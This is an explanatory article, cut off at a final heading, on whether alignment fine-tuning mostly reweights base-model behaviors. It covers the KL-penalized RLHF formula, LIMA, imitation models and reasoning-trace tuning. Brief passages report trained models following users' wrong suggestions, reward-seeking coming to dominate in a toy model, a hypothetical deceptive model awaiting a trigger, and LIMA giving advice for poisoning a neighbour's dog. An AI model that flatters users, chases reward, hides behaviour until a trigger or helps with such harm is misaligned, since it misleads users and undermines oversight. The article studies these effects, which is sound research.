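# Does alignment fine-tuning mostly reweight behaviors already present in base models?

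## Base models, fine-tuning and what reweighting means

Developers train a large language model in two phases. During pretraining, a neural network learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of writing, much of it from the web. During post-training, developers train the same network further to follow instructions, answer questions helpfully and refuse some requests. According to the superficial alignment hypothesis, nearly all of a model's knowledge and ability comes from pretraining, and post-training mainly changes which of its existing ways of responding the model uses.

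If that is right, post-training mostly reweights outputs the model could already produce, which means it raises or lowers their probability. The claim's meaning depends heavily on what "could already produce" means, because the phrase can naturally be read to cover every possible output.

### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model handles text as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Given some text, the network outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary, often about 100,000 tokens, comes next. To generate text, a program draws one token according to those probabilities, appends it, and runs the network again on the longer text. The probability of a whole response is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on all the text before it.

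Pretraining adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its outputs, to reduce the loss. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually came next. A base model is one that has had only this training. It produces a plausible continuation of the text so far, which may not be an answer when that text is a question.

*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, a January 2022 post by OpenAI, contains a well-known example. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old in a few sentences, GPT-3, a base model, continued with four more requests of the same kind, about gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution. On the web, such a request could easily be part of a list of exercises. "It's trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage," Jan Leike, then head of alignment research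 at OpenAI, said in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022). InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of GPT-3, answered with a short account of people going to the moon and taking pictures. GPT-3's list is not good evidence that the model had learned nothing about the moon landing in pretraining.

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). People write or collect example prompts with good responses, then train the network on them. The next-token loss is the same as in pretraining, and only the text differs.

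Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) often follows. The model produces pairs of responses, human labelers mark the one they prefer, and a second network, the reward model, learns to give scores that reproduce those choices. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out the usual assumption behind the scores, the Bradley–Terry model. On that assumption a labeler prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ with probability

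$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)}},$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two rewards, so that only the difference between them counts. The language model then trains to produce responses with high scores. Nobody writes a target response at this stage. The model samples its own, and training makes the high-scoring ones likelier.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) works the same way but replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as a test of whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. It is the main method behind recent "reasoning" models, which write out their working at length before they answer.

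The idea that fine-tuning mostly brings out existing ability is older than the hypothesis. In the 2022 post, OpenAI suggested that its procedure "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to elicit with prompts alone, partly because the fine-tuning used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. Labelers also preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion weights to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, which fits the idea that GPT-3 had the ability but lacked the right habits. A small share of compute is a reason to expect little new learning, but it doesn't prove it, and the share may not stay small. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (Soubki, Tan and Cranmer, 2026) describes the compute that developers use for reinforcement learning as growing rapidly.

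### Three readings of the hypothesis

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) named the hypothesis in *LIMA* and gave it its standard wording. They wrote that a model gains its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment then shows the model which "subdistribution of formats" to use in its replies to people. The web contains quarrels, exam papers, recipes and encyclopedia articles, and a base model can continue any of them. A subdistribution is one part of that mixture, in this case the part that reads like a helpful assistant. Zhou and colleagues inferred that a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model, and tested this with 1,000 examples.

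Their sentence runs together several claims that can come apart.

One version of the claim is that facts and skills come from pretraining and that post-training adds few of either. This claim about knowledge doesn't settle how the base model behaves. A base model might have learned all the chemistry in its training text and still almost never refuse a dangerous chemistry question, so a fine-tuned model's refusals could be new behavior that draws on knowledge from pretraining.

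The reweighting claim proper is that the fine-tuned model's behaviors already had appreciable probability in the base model, and that post-training made them more likely. This is a stronger claim than the knowledge reading. It can be false even where the knowledge reading is true, if post-training combines familiar skills in an order that the base model would almost never have produced.

The style reading gives post-training the smallest role. It holds that post-training changes the tone, length and layout of answers but not their substance. Zhou and colleagues encourage this reading when they write that alignment can be a matter of learning "the style or format for interacting with users".

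Suppose a base model solves a certain mathematics problem in 5% of its attempts, and the fine-tuned model solves it in 90%. This result is consistent with the knowledge reading, and also with the probability reading, since 5% is appreciable by most standards. It contradicts the style reading, because a correct answer differs from a wrong one in more than style. *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*, from the machine-learning newsletter Interconnects, takes almost the same position. It endorses the view that post-training extracts and amplifies valuable behaviors in the base model, but it calls the superficial alignment hypothesis wrong, because reinforcement learning on mathematics problems teaches base models to write long reasoning and raises their scores on many reasoning tests. Much of the dispute over the hypothesis is between people who use the term for different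 claims.

In *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) trace the trouble with the hypothesis to its wording, which leaves "knowledge", "capabilities" and "subdistribution of formats" undefined. They note that some critics assume a model that already has the knowledge for a task should reach its best performance after very little fine-tuning, so these critics count continued improvement with more data as evidence against the hypothesis. A defender can reply that the original sentence doesn't imply that performance will level off quickly, although the corollary about small example sets comes close to implying it.

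### The reweighting formula

The probability reading has a mathematical core, which comes from the form of reinforcement learning used in RLHF. It needs a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another, and the standard choice is the KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler). For a fixed prompt, let $\pi_0(y)$ be the original model's probability of response $y$ and $\pi(y)$ the new model's. Then

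$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}.$$

The divergence is the average, over responses drawn from the new model, of the log of the ratio between the new model's probability for a response and the original model's. It is measured in nats with natural logarithms and in bits with base-2 logarithms. If the original model gives two possible answers 50% each and the new one gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.37 nats, or 0.53 bits. It is zero only when the two distributions are identical. It is infinite if the new model gives any probability to a response to which the original gave none.

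RLHF typically maximizes average reward minus a penalty proportional to this divergence:

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The number $\beta$ sets how much a given departure from the original model must increase the reward to be worthwhile. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, explain that the penalty is there because, without it, the best possible policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on the few tied for first place, and the model no longer generates varied text.

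The best distribution under the penalized objective has a closed form, and the derivation, which Rafailov and colleagues give in full, is short. Dividing the objective by $-\beta$ turns the maximization into a minimization of

$$\sum_y \pi(y)\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\right]=\sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}.$$

The denominator on the right is nearly a probability distribution. It only fails to sum to one. So let $Z=\sum_y \pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$ be its sum, and define

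$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The quantity to minimize is now $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z$. Since $Z$ does not depend on $\pi$, only the KL divergence matters. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the minimum is at $\pi=\pi^*$.

At the optimum of KL-penalized reinforcement learning, the new probability of a response is its old probability multiplied by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$, where $r(y)$ is the response's reward, and divided by a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Korbak and colleagues point out that this has the form of Bayes' rule, with the original model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. Filtering the original model's outputs would give the same distribution without any training, if each sampled response were kept with a probability proportional to $e^{r(y)/\beta}$.

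The formula gives two responses with equal reward the same multiplier, so the ratio between their probabilities does not change. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proves this for rewards that depend only on whether an answer is correct. Correct answers gain probability as a group, but each keeps the same share of the group's total.

### From 1% to 99%

The multiplier is easiest to see in odds, the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Take a behavior that the base model shows in 1% of its responses to some prompt, such as answering the question directly. Suppose every response of that kind earns the same reward, every other response earns the same lower reward, and the gap between them is $\Delta$. Dividing the formula for one kind by the formula for the other cancels $Z$ and leaves

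$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times e^{\Delta/\beta}.$$

Raising a probability from 1% to 99% changes the odds from 1/99 to 99, a factor of $99\times 99=9{,}801$. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is about 9.19, so a reward advantage of roughly $9.2\beta$ is enough. The divergence between the two distributions is then about 4.5 nats.

Whether $9.2\beta$ is large depends on $\beta$. Rafailov and colleagues, whose method optimizes the same penalized objective directly from preference pairs, use 0.1 by default. At that value the required advantage is 0.92, which under the Bradley–Terry model means labelers prefer the behavior about 71% of the time. So in the ideal case, a fairly mild human preference turns a one-in-a-hundred behavior into a nearly universal one. At $\beta=0.5$, which they use for summarization, the same shift requires labelers to prefer the behavior 99% of the time.

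A fine-tuned model can therefore look completely different from its base model even if fine-tuning only reweighted existing behaviors. Someone who sampled each model once would see an assistant from the fine-tuned model and, 99 times out of 100, something else from the base model.

The same arithmetic for other starting points, each with 99% as the end point, looks like this:

| Starting probability | Odds grow by a factor of | Reward advantage needed | Average draws to see the behavior once |
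|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 891 | 6.8β | 10 |
| 1% | 9,801 | 9.2β | 100 |
| 0.1% | 98,901 | 11.5β | 1,000 |
| One in a million | about 99 million | 18.4β | 1 million |
| One in a trillion | about 99 trillion | 32.2β | 1 trillion |

Each tenfold drop in a behavior's starting probability adds only about $2.3\beta$ to the reward advantage needed to promote it, but multiplies the expected number of samples needed to find it by ten. Very rare behaviors are therefore easy to promote in theory, but hard to promote in a training run that has to sample a behavior by chance before it can reward it.

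### Why "already present" needs a budget

The last row of the table shows a problem with the whole idea. The formula treats a one-in-a-trillion behavior the same as a behavior at 10%, but few people would say the base model already does something that rare.

The difficulty comes from the final step of the network's computation, the softmax. The network gives each token $i$ in its vocabulary a score $z_i$, and the softmax converts the scores into probabilities:

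$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so every token has some probability at every position. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so, as Wu and colleagues note, every finite response has some probability too, unless the sampling program deliberately cuts off unlikely tokens. A base model therefore gives positive probability to a flawless proof of an unsolved conjecture and to any string of gibberish of the same length.

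It follows that any change from one such model to another counts as reweighting. Soubki and colleagues' analysis makes this explicit. They define the weight of an output as its probability after a training step divided by its probability before, and show that the average level of any trait that can be read off the outputs, $T$, changes by

$$\Delta T=\mathrm{Cov}(\omega,s),$$

where $\omega$ is the weight, $s$ is the amount of the trait in an output, and the covariance runs over outputs of the model before the step. This is the Price equation, which biologists use to describe how selection shifts the average of a trait in a population. The only condition is that no output goes from zero probability to a positive one, and with a softmax none does. In experiments with a small language model, their estimates from the equation closely matched the change that they measured in a trait. That is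 a useful check on the estimates. It cannot show that training merely selects among old behaviors, since the equation would hold equally well if training had taught the model something entirely new.

Even an untrained network gives every possible answer a probability above zero. With random weights and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, it gives each token a probability of very roughly one in 100,000, so a particular 200-token answer has a probability of about $10^{-1000}$. A reward advantage of about $2{,}300\beta$ would bring out that answer. If "already present" only means having a probability above zero, the assistant is already present in a network that has never seen any text, and its presence in a base model cannot be a discovery about pretraining.

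The claim has content only if it sets a limit, and there are two natural kinds. The first is a limit on how unlikely the behavior was in the base model. Wu and colleagues count a question as accessible to a model only if the total probability of all its correct responses exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$. They use the total because any single long response is very improbable, even from a fine-tuned model that always gives a response of that kind. In practice the number of samples sets the threshold. A behavior with probability $s$ appears at least once in $n$ independent draws with probability $1-(1-s)^n$, so a behavior with a probability of one in 10,000 will be missing from a batch of 8,192 draws about 44% of the time. Wu and colleagues calculate that even after 8,192 draws without a success, the true rate could be as high as about one in 2,700 at the 95% confidence level. Failing to see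 a behavior therefore only puts an upper bound on its probability. Whether a behavior passes the threshold also depends on the prompt, since a base model that almost never answers a bare question may answer readily when a few worked examples come first.

The other kind of limit is on information. Vergara-Browne and colleagues ask how short a program can be and still reach a given score on a task when it has access to the model's weights. A behavior that a program of a few kilobytes can bring out was present in a much stronger sense than one that takes gigabytes. However, they found no principled program size below which adaptation counts as superficial, and they decline to name one. There is no principled cutoff for $\varepsilon$ either. This does not seem to refute the hypothesis, but it makes whether a behavior was already present a matter of degree.

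### How far real training follows the formula

The derivation assumes that training can produce any distribution over responses. A real network has a fixed architecture, and all its responses depend on the same weights, so making one response more likely also affects others. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that the network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, in which case training searches for a close approximation.

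In RLHF, the reference model $\pi_0$ is normally the model after SFT, as Rafailov and colleagues specify, not the base model. The formula therefore does not describe the step from the base model to the SFT model. SFT raises the probability of the responses in its training examples, however unlikely they were before, and has no penalty for drifting away from the base model. If the SFT model stays close to the base model, that is because the training was brief or the examples were already fairly likely, and only experiments can settle whether this is so.

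The KL penalty is often weak. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites experiments by Gao and colleagues that compared an explicit KL penalty with stopping training early. At a given divergence from the starting model, the penalty achieved a higher score from the reward model but no more of the true reward that the score approximates. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the penalty is optional. Without it, the optimum is no longer a mild reweighting of the starting model's outputs, and the model stays near its starting point mostly because training ends.

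Real runs also tend to narrow the model's outputs more than the formula would. *Beyond the Sampled Token* (2025) tracked the probabilities of the top-ranked and lower-ranked candidates for each token during RLVR with GRPO, a common algorithm that samples a group of answers to each problem and favors those that score above the group's average. The gap between the top candidate and the rest kept widening, and the sampled token was increasingly often the top candidate. Likelier answers crowd out equally good ones, whose relative shares would stay the same in the ideal case.

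The largest departure concerns rare behaviors. In the formula, the multiplier depends only on reward, so a behavior at 1% and a behavior at one in a million gain the same factor for the same advantage. Training on samples works differently. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) models reinforcement learning with a rule in which each batch of training adds

$$\Delta\theta=\kappa\eta\cdot p\cdot\bar{A}$$

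to a behavior's log-weight. Here $p$ is the share of sampled responses that show the behavior, $\bar{A}$ is their average advantage in reward, and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant of the training recipe. At equal advantage, a behavior at 1% gains 10,000 times as much per batch as one at one in a million, and in most batches the rarer behavior never appears and gains nothing. The Beam developers fitted the constant on a single run and used the rule to forecast, from the model as it stood after SFT, how rewards and some kinds of misbehavior would develop. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics*, from an alignment research group, calls this pattern "rich-get-richer".

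However, in *Physics of RL*, another toy model, reward-seeking (reasoning about what will earn reward) can start from a very low probability and still dominate after training if the training tasks are diverse enough. A low starting probability alone therefore does not determine the outcome, but toy models cannot settle which effect is stronger in a frontier training run.

### What post-training can and cannot do

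*The Coverage Principle* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) argues that post-training and picking the best of many samples can each succeed if and only if the pretrained model already puts enough probability on good responses. If this condition is strict in practice, a base model that never gets near a correct solution will not learn one from being rewarded for correct solutions, and the developer will need better pretraining or demonstrations from another source. But an ability that the base model shows one time in a hundred is easy to bring out, both for the developer and for anyone else who has the weights. A safety test that covers only a fine-tuned model's ordinary behavior could therefore miss much of what the model can do.

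The formula is symmetric, so it also applies to behavior that developers want to remove. A reward disadvantage of $9.2\beta$ reduces a behavior's probability from 1% to about one in 970,000. Over a billion responses to similar prompts, the behavior would still appear roughly a thousand times. No finite penalty reduces the probability to zero, and the behavior may start from a much higher probability on a different prompt.

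Reweighting can also affect behaviors that the reward doesn't target. Soubki and colleagues trained a model with half a billion weights on multiple-choice arithmetic, with a user's suggested answer in each prompt, and rewarded only correct answers. When the suggestions in training were right at least half the time, the trained model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the test. Agreeing with the user had coincided with correct answers often enough that training reinforced both. This is one small model on one narrow task, but the mechanism requires only a correlation between a trait and the reward. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by the AI safety organization Apollo Research, explains that studying such pressures is useful because developers who know which ones make a misaligned trait more common can change the training. How much developers could foresee by examining a model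 before reinforcement learning depends on whether the probability reading holds. If post-training mostly amplifies behaviors that already appear in 1% or 0.1% of samples, a few thousand samples would reveal most of the candidates, but if it regularly builds behaviors that the earlier model would not produce in a trillion attempts, sampling beforehand would not reveal them.

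## Fine-tuning on about a thousand examples

A direct way to test how far SFT takes a model from its base is to use very little SFT and see how good the resulting assistant is. Zhou and colleagues, most of them at Meta, did this in 2023 with a model they named LIMA, short for "Less Is More for Alignment". Much of the later argument over the superficial alignment hypothesis starts from their results.

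### The LIMA experiment

The team started with LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta with 65 billion weights. They fine-tuned it on exactly 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in all, and used no reinforcement learning. LLaMA was pretrained on more than a trillion tokens, so the fine-tuning set was less than a millionth the size of the pretraining text.

Of the 1,000 examples, 400 came from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, 200 from the how-to site wikiHow, and 150 from a Reddit forum where people write stories on request. Another 50 came from an existing collection of language tasks, and the researchers wrote the remaining 200 themselves. They wanted varied questions with answers in the uniform style of a helpful assistant. From Stack Exchange, they kept only well-rated answers of 1,200 to 4,096 characters that didn't use the first person or refer to other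 answers.

Held-out loss, the usual signal for when to stop training, was misleading for LIMA. As training went on, the model's loss on held-out Stack Exchange answers got worse while its responses got better, so the team chose a stopping point by hand. LIMA's improvement as an assistant therefore didn't come from better prediction of text like its training examples.

For the main test, each model gave one response to each of 300 new prompts. Crowd workers compared LIMA's response with another model's and picked the better one, or marked neither as significantly better. They rated LIMA's response equal to or better than that of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, in 43% of cases. The figure was 58% against Bard, Google's chatbot at the time, and 65% against DaVinci003, an earlier OpenAI model trained with RLHF.

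The researchers also graded 50 of LIMA's responses themselves. They rated 50% excellent and found that 12% failed to do what the prompt asked. On 20 prompts unlike anything in the training set, 45% of responses were excellent and 20% failed. The sample is small, but it bears on the hypothesis more directly than the comparison with GPT-4, because the training examples could not have taught the model how to answer these prompts.

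Three smaller tests used a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, with ChatGPT grading helpfulness from 1 to 6. Training on 2,000 varied Stack Exchange questions gave clearly better results than training on 2,000 wikiHow articles, whose prompts are all "how to" questions. Removing the quality filter on the Stack Exchange answers lowered the score by half a point. Increasing the amount of the same data by up to sixteen times had no effect.

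Adding a few training examples could have large effects. LIMA's original training set had no conversations, and in 6 of 10 test conversations the model lost track of the conversation within three exchanges. The team then added 30 example dialogues and trained again from the base model. The share of excellent replies rose from 45% to 76%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. In another trial, six examples with detailed layout requirements were enough for the model to write a marketing plan with all the sections the user had listed, although no training example contained a marketing plan.

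LIMA's weak point was safety. In thirteen of its training examples, the assistant refused all or part of a harmful request. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts, but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When a user wrote about slipping something into a neighbor's dog's food in a way that would look natural, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and gave dosing guidelines.

### What the comparison left out

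A critique on the forum LessWrong, *MetaAI*, objects first to the way the headline figures count ties. "Equal or preferred" lumps together the cases where LIMA won and those where the rater saw no significant difference. The critique separates them and also estimates how often raters would have preferred LIMA if they had been forced to choose, on the assumption that preferences follow a bell curve:

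| Rival | LIMA preferred | Neither | Rival preferred | Estimated LIMA share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% | 64% |
| DaVinci003 | 44% | 21% | 35% | 54% |
| Bard | 33% | 25% | 42% | 45% |
| Claude | 24% | 22% | 54% | 34% |
| GPT-4 | 18% | 25% | 57% | 29% |

A 29% share against GPT-4 is still impressive for 1,000 examples, but it falls some way short of Zhou and colleagues' claim that such a model can "compete with the state of the art".

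The choice of comparison models is a bigger problem. GPT-4, Claude, Bard and DaVinci003 were built on different base models from LIMA's, so a win or loss against them mixes the effects of pretraining and post-training. Only Alpaca 65B shared LIMA's base, LLaMA 65B. It was fine-tuned on 52,000 examples, and LIMA beat it about two to one, which is good evidence that careful selection can matter more than quantity. The study does not include the comparison that would test the hypothesis, between LLaMA 65B fine-tuned on 1,000 examples and LLaMA 65B after full SFT and RLHF.

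The developers of the rival models also had other aims. *MetaAI* argues that developers use RLHF mainly to make harmful, false or abusive output rarer. A chatbot that gave slightly better answers but abused its users 10% of the time could still win a preference test. Zhou and colleagues ran their 30 sensitive prompts on LIMA alone, so we can't tell whether its 80% rate of safe responses was good for the time. *MetaAI* also argues that a small example set can never rule out bad behavior, since a deceptive character who behaves well until some trigger would fit the examples equally well. A commenter replied that ruling out bad behavior was never part of the hypothesis. Both have a point, because Zhou and colleagues wrote that a small set could "sufficiently" tune a model but didn't say how reliable the model had to be.

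Finally, the study reported no standard tests of ability, such as exams in general knowledge or programming. This matters because a claim about where "knowledge and capabilities" come from needs some measure of them, and ratings of single responses turned out to be a poor one. Another commenter thought the omission mattered little, because alignment training hardly changes scores on such tests.

### Style without accuracy

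Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) showed in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such ratings can be badly misleading. They fine-tuned three base models, with 1.5 to 13 billion weights, on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers compared the models' responses with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which model wrote which response. The workers rated about 70% of the best imitator's responses as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

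The imitators did no better than their base models on tests of ability, and sometimes did worse. On Natural Questions, a set of factual questions that people typed into a search engine, LLaMA 13B answered 20% correctly before training on conversations and 15% after, while ChatGPT answered 31%. Scores on a broad knowledge exam and a programming test did not rise either, however much imitation data the team added, but they did rise with a larger base model.

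The imitators had picked up ChatGPT's style. When ChatGPT answered with a list, the base model also did so 13% of the time, the imitator 81%, and a second sample from ChatGPT 83%. The share of responses in an authoritative tone rose from 57% for the base model to 98% for the imitator. In one example, the imitator compared two learning algorithms in an answer laid out like ChatGPT's, from the opening overview to the closing summary, but the substance was completely wrong.

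These results weaken LIMA's evidence but support its hypothesis. If raters reward confident, well-organized text, then LIMA's ratings are mainly evidence that 1,000 examples can teach a model to write that way. But the flat test scores are what one would expect if knowledge comes from pretraining. Gudibande and colleagues draw that conclusion, describing fine-tuning as a lightweight way to get a model to extract what it knows.

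One result fits the reweighting view less well. When the team trained LLaMA 13B on 6,000 ChatGPT-written questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, its score on that benchmark rose from 20% to 27%. The gain may come partly from new facts in ChatGPT's answers and partly from practice in giving short answers, which matters because the untuned model was tested without any worked examples.

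### Abilities that keep improving

To study the effect of targeted data further, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, with 7 to 70 billion weights. They trained each model on one task at a time: school mathematics, questions that need two steps of factual recall, programming, or following detailed instructions. They increased the training sets from 100 examples to as many as 10,000 and measured the results with standard tests.

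Accuracy $P$ rose with the number of examples $D$ roughly as a power law,

$$P = a\,D^{1/b}.$$

For Llama 3 with 8 billion weights on school mathematics, the fitted values are $a\approx 19.5$ and $b\approx 7.7$. The curve gives about 36% accuracy at 100 examples, 48% at 1,000 and 62% at 7,500. Each tenfold increase in data multiplies accuracy by about 1.35. In programming, it multiplies the same model's accuracy by only 1.10. The mathematics curve would pass 100% at around 280,000 examples, so it must flatten before then.

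Both sides can cite this curve. Training on 100 examples gives more than half of the accuracy reached with 7,500, as the hypothesis would suggest. But accuracy does not level off at 1,000 examples, although LIMA's helpfulness grades might lead one to expect a plateau there.

To see what was still improving, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o label the cause of each wrong answer. Format errors dropped sharply with the first 100 examples and then changed little, while reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling. The correlations they report are less informative than this trend, because in mathematics the total number of mistakes correlated almost as strongly with format errors ($r^2=0.93$) as with reasoning errors ($r^2=0.98$).

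One reason style levels off first is that every training example shows the same format, while the reasoning differs from problem to problem. An answer is also right only if every step is. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves about 59% of five-step problems, and one that gets each step right 97% of the time solves about 86%. Accuracy can therefore keep rising for a long time through small gains in reliability, without the model learning any new kind of step. That would count against the style reading of the hypothesis but not against the probability reading. Raghavendra and colleagues did not sample the base models many times per problem, so their data can't show how often those models already produced the right solutions.

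They also tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on the LIMA examples and another on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared their responses using the LIMA study's instructions, it preferred the LIMA copy's about 84% of the time. GPT-4o did favor the more accurate model on the two-step factual questions, so preference ratings are not always wrong, but they are unreliable where a fluent explanation can hide a wrong answer.

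Another of their experiments directly tested the claim about knowledge. The team collected 100 news events from after the base model's training data ended and wrote two questions about each. One asked for the fact itself, such as who had the most streamed song of 2023 on Spotify. The other required a further step, such as naming that singer's father. They then fine-tuned the model on the direct questions, with the event and the answer as the response. High scores on the direct questions mean little after that training, but the model had not seen the two-step questions, and its accuracy on them rose from 12% to 37%. In a copy first trained on two-step questions about older facts, accuracy rose from 27% to 55%.

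So fine-tuning on 100 examples gave the model facts that pretraining could not have supplied, and the model could partly combine them with what it knew. The word "almost" in the original hypothesis allows for this. The team also concludes that earlier practice in reasoning helps a model absorb new facts, but the fine-tuning result supports this only weakly, because the difference between gains of 25 and 28 points is well within the noise for 100 questions. The effect is much clearer when the news event is in the prompt, where the practiced copy reached 71% and the base model 34%.

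### A thousand reasoning traces

Performance on school mathematics kept improving past 1,000 examples, but in early 2025 two teams reported that about 1,000 examples could produce large gains on much harder problems. Both teams used long worked solutions, in which the writer tries approaches, checks results and backtracks after mistakes.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, gathered 59,029 questions and had a Google reasoning model write out its working for each. They chose 1,000 for quality, difficulty and variety, and used them to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which took 26 minutes on 16 processors. The model's score on the 30 problems of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for strong high-school students, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. It reached 56.7% with a method called budget forcing, which replaces the stop signal with the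 word "Wait" whenever the model is about to stop reasoning. The model then continues and often corrects itself.

In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same Qwen model on 817 problems chosen from a pool of tens of millions. Its score on the same contest, measured with a different sampling method, rose from 16.5% to 57.1%. The model also improved on contest problems in Chinese, although the training set had none.

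Both teams see this as LIMA's result extended from chat to reasoning. Muennighoff and colleagues suggest that "the ability to perform reasoning is already present in our model" and that fine-tuning activates it. The best support for this may be that, by their own grading, only 53.6% of the 1,000 training solutions reached the right answer. Examples that are wrong nearly half the time are a poor source of mathematical facts, but they can still demonstrate how to work at length and check one's steps.

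Ye and colleagues also fine-tuned an older model, Qwen1.5, on the same 817 examples, and it reached only 10.0% on the AIME problems. The newer Qwen model has the same architecture and size but had much more mathematics and code in its pretraining. If the examples alone had taught the ability, both models should have gained it. However, the two models also differ in their post-training, so the gap cannot be attributed to pretraining alone.

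The same issue affects the main results, because the starting model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, was already fine-tuned. Alibaba's post-training may have instilled some of the behavior that light tuning brought out. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) cites the 1,000-example result as revealing that reasoning is latent in "pretrained weights", but an experiment on this starting model can't establish that. The follow-up, s1.1, replaced the Google solutions with ones from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), s1.1 covers several model sizes, all Qwen. A stronger test would start from a 2026 base model whose pretraining data are public.

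"A thousand examples" also understates how much training data was used. Each LIMO solution could run to 16,384 tokens, so 817 of them could hold up to 13 million tokens, many times LIMA's total. Choosing which examples to include also adds information. Training on a random 1,000 examples from the s1 pool gave 36.7% on AIME, compared with 50.0% for the chosen 1,000 and 53.3% for all 59,000. The test has 30 problems, so the chosen examples led to four more correct answers than the random ones and one fewer than the full pool. More data can still help, since a version of the Qwen 32B model that DeepSeek trained on 800,000 reasoning examples scored 72.6%.

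### Tuning without instructions

In all these experiments, the examples demonstrated the behavior the researchers wanted. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) removed that demonstration by deleting the instructions from LIMA's examples. They fine-tuned two base models, Llama 2 and OLMo, each with 7 billion weights, on the responses alone, so the training data contained good responses without showing which request each one answered.

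The tuned models still followed instructions. They were tested on AlpacaEval, in which a language model judges pairs of responses, with a correction for length. The response-only Llama 2 won 43.3% of comparisons against the same base model tuned on LIMA in the ordinary way, where 50% would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won 2.4% against the same opponent.

Hewitt and colleagues took pairs of instructions and checked whether a model gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than the response to the other one. The Llama 2 base model did so 80.4% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 77.4%, so the base model could already match responses to instructions about as well as the tuned one. This suggests that the base model failed to respond because other continuations, such as another request of the same kind, were more likely than any response. Among these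 experiments, this is about the clearest case of reweighting.

They then trained on single narrow tasks, using responses that would be wrong for nearly any other request:

| Training data | Llama 2 win rate | OLMo win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| 374 short Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| 1,000 school mathematics problems | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| 571 poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
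| 1,000 recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| 1,000 chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

A model tuned only on poems used ordinary prose to answer a question about how US states got their names. The chess-tuned models were the exception, replying to almost everything with a list of moves.

Finally, the team did without training and wrote three rules by hand. At each position they multiplied the base model's probability for a token $w$, given the text so far $x$, by a score from the rules:

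$$p(w\mid x)=\frac{p_{\text{base}}(w\mid x)\;p_{\text{rules}}(w\mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The first rule makes it steadily likelier that the response ends as it gets longer. Another raises or lowers 15 particular tokens by fixed amounts, and the last penalizes tokens that the response has already used. None of them depends on the instruction, so whatever is relevant in a reply must come from the base model. With the rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of comparisons against its LIMA-tuned version, up from 2.4%. Removing any one rule brought this down to between 10% and 16%. The replies were coherent but often not very good, and the team says that only one of the three it printed, on how to play kickball, is really a good answer. Simple reweighting gets a recognizable assistant out of this base model, though clearly a worse one than 1,000 examples do.

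### From "few examples suffice" to "nothing new was learned"

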